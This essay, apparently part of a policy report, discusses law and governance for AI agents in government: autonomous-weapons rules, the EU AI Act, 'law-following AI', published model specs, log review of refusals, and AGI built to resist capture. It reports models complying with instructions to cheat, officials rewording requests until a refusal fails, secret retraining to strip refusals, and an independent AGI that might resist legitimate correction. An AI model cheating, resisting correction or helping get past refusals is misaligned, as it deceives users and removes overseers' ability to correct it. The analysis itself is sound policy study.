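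The 2023 version of a Pentagon directive requires that autonomous weapons let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy defense secretary can waive the review in an emergency. The directive doesn't ban weapons that choose their own targets.

Congress has mainly asked for information, requiring the Pentagon to report which autonomous weapons it approves and any changes to the directive. It has also declared that AI should not weaken the need for human action in carrying out a nuclear launch order. By mid-November 2026, it had not written either of Anthropic's two limits into law and was still arguing about purchased data.

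The European Union restricts police use of AI more tightly. Since February 2025 its AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for a few purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing an imminent attack. A judge or an independent authority normally has to approve each use. The Act also forbids using a person's profile alone to predict whether they will commit a crime. A minister can't waive these rules the way an American official can waive the budget office's. But national security is exempt, and each country's own authorities enforce the bans. For example, Hungarian authorities had the first responsibility for stopping Hungary's plan to identify Pride marchers with facial recognition, which digital rights groups argued broke the Act.

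Both systems also assume that the person who breaks the law has something to lose. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) explains that this assumption fails for AI agents, which can't go to prison or lose a pension. Federal law makes it a crime for a human official to wilfully deprive someone of their constitutional rights, and victims can sue state officials for damages. These threats still deter people, although immunity rules and indemnities weaken them.

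O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a prisoner who needs daily medicine to save his eyesight. He insults a guard, and the warden forges a doctor's note that stops the medicine. The prisoner goes partly blind. Today he could sue the warden for violating his rights, and the state would probably pay. Now suppose an AI agent runs the prison and does the same thing. The prisoner can't sue the agent, because it isn't a legal person. The staff aren't liable, because the forged note deceived them. In some states sovereign immunity protects the state itself, which leaves him with nobody to sue.

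### Agents that refuse illegal orders

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law require AI agents in sensitive government jobs to be "law-following". Such an agent works loyally for its principal (whoever gives it instructions) but refuses illegal orders and won't use illegal means to carry out legal ones. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when getting caught would harm its principal more than the crime would help.

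*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that the proposal builds on the law of agency, which assumes that a person acting for someone else still has their own duty to obey the law. O'Keefe and colleagues would extend such duties directly to AI agents. They would also bar AI agents from some government roles unless developers could show that the agents reliably follow the law, much as the armed forces and the FBI reject people with certain criminal records.

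Earlier writers imagined programmers translating statutes into code, which would work only for simple rules. Current models can read the statutes directly. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that GPT-3.5's best grade in law school exams in 2022 was a B, while OpenAI's later o3 earned several A+ grades. Models probably have enough legal knowledge to recognise most clearly illegal orders. But they may not refuse them, because training methods do not yet make models follow any set of rules reliably.

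A simpler answer would be to keep AI agents out of government. O'Keefe and colleagues don't rule this out, but they give three reasons to doubt it: citizens would miss out on better services, officials may need trusted AI to check on private AI, and a government might abandon the ban once foreign rivals automated. They also see a benefit for liberty if people's own AI agents reliably obeyed the law, because the state would then have less reason to monitor them.

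### What the companies tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules for how their models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* shapes the training of its models, though the company warns that their behaviour may not always match it. The document compares Claude to a soldier who won't fire on peaceful protesters. It tells Claude to "refuse to assist with actions that would help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", a passage quoted in the California Law Review article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*. Claude should refuse even when the request comes from Anthropic.

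OpenAI is warier of models that judge their users' aims. The company explains in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that benefiting humanity is its own goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". Models should follow a chain of command that starts with the published rules, followed by instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. The rules still set limits, and the 2025 version listed persecution and mass surveillance among the harms that models should never be used to facilitate. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the rules around five values in October 2026, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

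It isn't clear that these rules apply to the models governments use for their most sensitive work. When Anthropic published its constitution in January 2026, it said that the document covered its general-access models but didn't fully fit some specialised ones. It had earlier advertised Claude Gov as refusing less often when handling classified material. OpenAI said publicly that it would keep control of its safeguards under its Pentagon deal. Neither company appears to have published the full behavioural rules for the models it supplies for classified work.

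There is also little public evidence on whether models refuse to help someone seize power. The closest test is a 2025 *Nature* study of ordinary cheating, in which Nils Köbis and colleagues paid people according to the die rolls they reported and let them delegate the reporting to a human or AI agent. When people explicitly told the agent to cheat, language models complied far more often than humans did. Cheating fell most when the user's own instructions explicitly banned it, but a corrupt official wouldn't include such a ban. The models dated from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better. A coup is also much more obviously wrong than misreporting a die roll, although most of the individual tasks involved may look just as routine.

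Even if a model refuses nearly all illegal requests, someone still needs to read its logs. Suppose it refuses an illegal request 99% of the time, and an official keeps rewording the request. After 100 tries, he has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). Now suppose an independent reviewer catches 5% of the refused requests. On each try, the official has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 4.95% chance of being caught, so his chance of succeeding before the reviewer catches him is 1/5.95, or about 17%. If the reviewer catches 20% of refused requests, his chance falls to about 5%.

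This assumes that each attempt is independent and that the reviewer doesn't work for the official. Forethought recommends both logging and refusals, partly because some abuses become visible only over many sessions. It also recommends that models alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup.

### Unjust, silent and disputed law

Law-following AI would enforce an unjust law as readily as a just one. Hungary's parliament banned the 2025 Pride march, so a law-following police AI might have identified the marchers and fined them, unless it treated European human rights law as overriding the ban. The human officials backed down, apparently for political reasons that such an AI would not be instructed to consider. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the law permits many immoral acts and sometimes requires them. The AI agents they propose would prevent a ruler from breaking the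 law but not from changing it first, which is how most democratic backsliding works.

The law also doesn't cover some of what AI makes possible. According to *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), some actions that are harmless when people take them become harmful when AI takes them at superhuman speed or scale. An officer who reads one stranger's public posts does little harm, but an agency that used AI to read everyone's could make people across the country afraid to speak. An AI agent that follows the law would do this work unless Congress had forbidden it. Laws that depend on intent pose another problem, because nobody has settled what it means for an AI to intend something.

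Then there are disputes over what the law means. Forethought considers three ways for a model to settle them, and finds a danger in each:

- It could follow the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, but the authors might have intentions that nobody else can see in the text.
- It could predict how a court or committee would rule. But if every soldier and official were a model that deferred to the committee, its members could take over the country by issuing absurd rulings.
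- It could interpret the text by itself, but it might then act on a loophole that no sensible person would accept.

Human institutions avoid the second danger because people would ignore a supreme court that declared itself the government. Forethought mainly advises testing models on a huge number of strange and controversial cases before deployment. That should catch many failures, but it could miss the ones that matter in a constitutional crisis, which tends to involve a case nobody anticipated.

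Requiring agents to refuse only clearly illegal orders would avoid some of these problems. In unclear cases, the agent could pass the decision to a named official and record who made it. Participants in the 2025 workshop also doubted that agents should obey every law to the letter, since people dislike perfect enforcement even of laws they support. The right threshold depends on the job. A benefits office can tolerate an agent that stops to ask, but O'Keefe and colleagues note that a weapon that wrongly refuses to fire on a lawful target could get allied soldiers killed.

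### Governments that change the model

A government that dislikes a model's refusals can try to have them removed. In a second story by Fisher, a general complains that an AI keeps refusing his orders as unethical, and he threatens to have the company's leaders hanged for treason. The company depends on the contract. The few employees with enough access retrain the model to obey its user, and nobody else at the company finds out.

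The threat is fanciful, but the method is plausible, and a government could use it on an open-weight model without the company's help. To make tampering easier to detect, Forethought suggests that developers compute a digital fingerprint of the weights straight after training and that several independent bodies keep copies. An inspector could then check that the model running in a ministry was the one auditors had approved. This would work only if the inspector could also find out whether the ministry was running a different model elsewhere.

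Fisher would have Congress approve each AI system the government uses, much as the Senate confirms cabinet members. In the Pentagon dispute, the D.C. Circuit treated Anthropic's training as a possible way of manipulating a product, so a company that trains its models to refuse officials risks exclusion. Congress could also remove that risk by requiring government models to refuse clearly illegal orders, because a supplier would then be obeying the law by training them to do so. A president with a loyal majority in Congress could get the requirement repealed, but he would have to do it in public.

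### Power for whoever writes the rules

A model that refuses officials gives power to whoever decided what it should refuse. An essay in Lawfare warns that thinking of Claude as a good person obscures the company that builds, configures and sells it. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, accepts that Anthropic needs to be able to revise such an early draft, but points out that the constitution doesn't specify who must approve a change. A rule against helping Anthropic seize power protects people less if a few of the company's executives can delete it.

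O'Keefe and colleagues think there is good reason to base an AI's refusals on law instead of a company's values. They cite Google's Gemini, which in 2024 refused to draw a white couple but drew couples of other races, and showed Nazi-era German soldiers as people of various races. Many people concluded that the company was imposing its employees' politics. By contrast, elected legislatures make statutes, and courts can settle disputes about them. OpenAI has a similar worry about its own role. It says that if its models chose which instructions to obey by OpenAI's view of the social good, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

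Basing an AI model's refusals on law doesn't remove the developer's power, because someone still has to train the model to interpret the law, but it gives outsiders a standard for criticising the result. The power to refuse is also smaller than the power to command, as long as the government has other ways to get the work done. If an AI agent won't draft an arrest warrant, a human officer can draft it and take responsibility. Once an agency has no human staff left, a refusal becomes a veto, which is a good reason to keep some people who can do the work.

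### AGI that serves no single controller

A more radical option is for liberal democracies to avoid building AGI that does whatever its operators want. Alignment research usually aims for intent alignment, which means making an AI try to do what its operator intends. The argument against this goal is that intent-aligned AGI would give its operators more power than any existing technology, and that someone would eventually abuse it. The first operators might be benevolent, but power could corrupt them, or worse people could replace them. This danger would last as long as the technology, whereas the danger of accidentally building a hostile AGI would mostly pass once developers knew how to avoid it.

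On this view, allowing only elected leaders to use AGI, under strict rules, wouldn't be enough. If a leader broke the rules, the AGI would still help him, and other people would have to stop someone far more powerful than they were. The proposed alternative is AGI independent enough to resist capture by any individual, while still respecting human rights and contributing to people's welfare. It would be less like a tool than an institution, such as a constitutional court or a university, where academic freedom makes it harder for a powerful person to turn research to private ends. Either states or regulated companies could own these systems, and people would live alongside them for many generations.

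An AGI designed to resist capture by a tyrant would respond to the central liberal fear, since every takeover scenario in this debate depends on an obedient machine. But it might also resist a legitimate government that was trying to correct it, and if its values were slightly wrong, nobody could fix them. The design target is also vaguer than "do what the operator wants", and researchers haven't solved even that. Whoever chose the system's values at the start would hold a power that the design denies to everyone after them.

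International competition makes this harder. A democracy that spent years on such a system could fall behind a rival whose AGI simply obeyed its ruler, but hurrying would make it more likely to build something hostile by mistake. One philosopher who defended the idea later came to think that AGI development might have to slow down radically for the transition to go well. Law-following AI needs much less independence. The agent remains loyal to its operator within the law, so any government, even a lawless one, can still correct it or switch it off.
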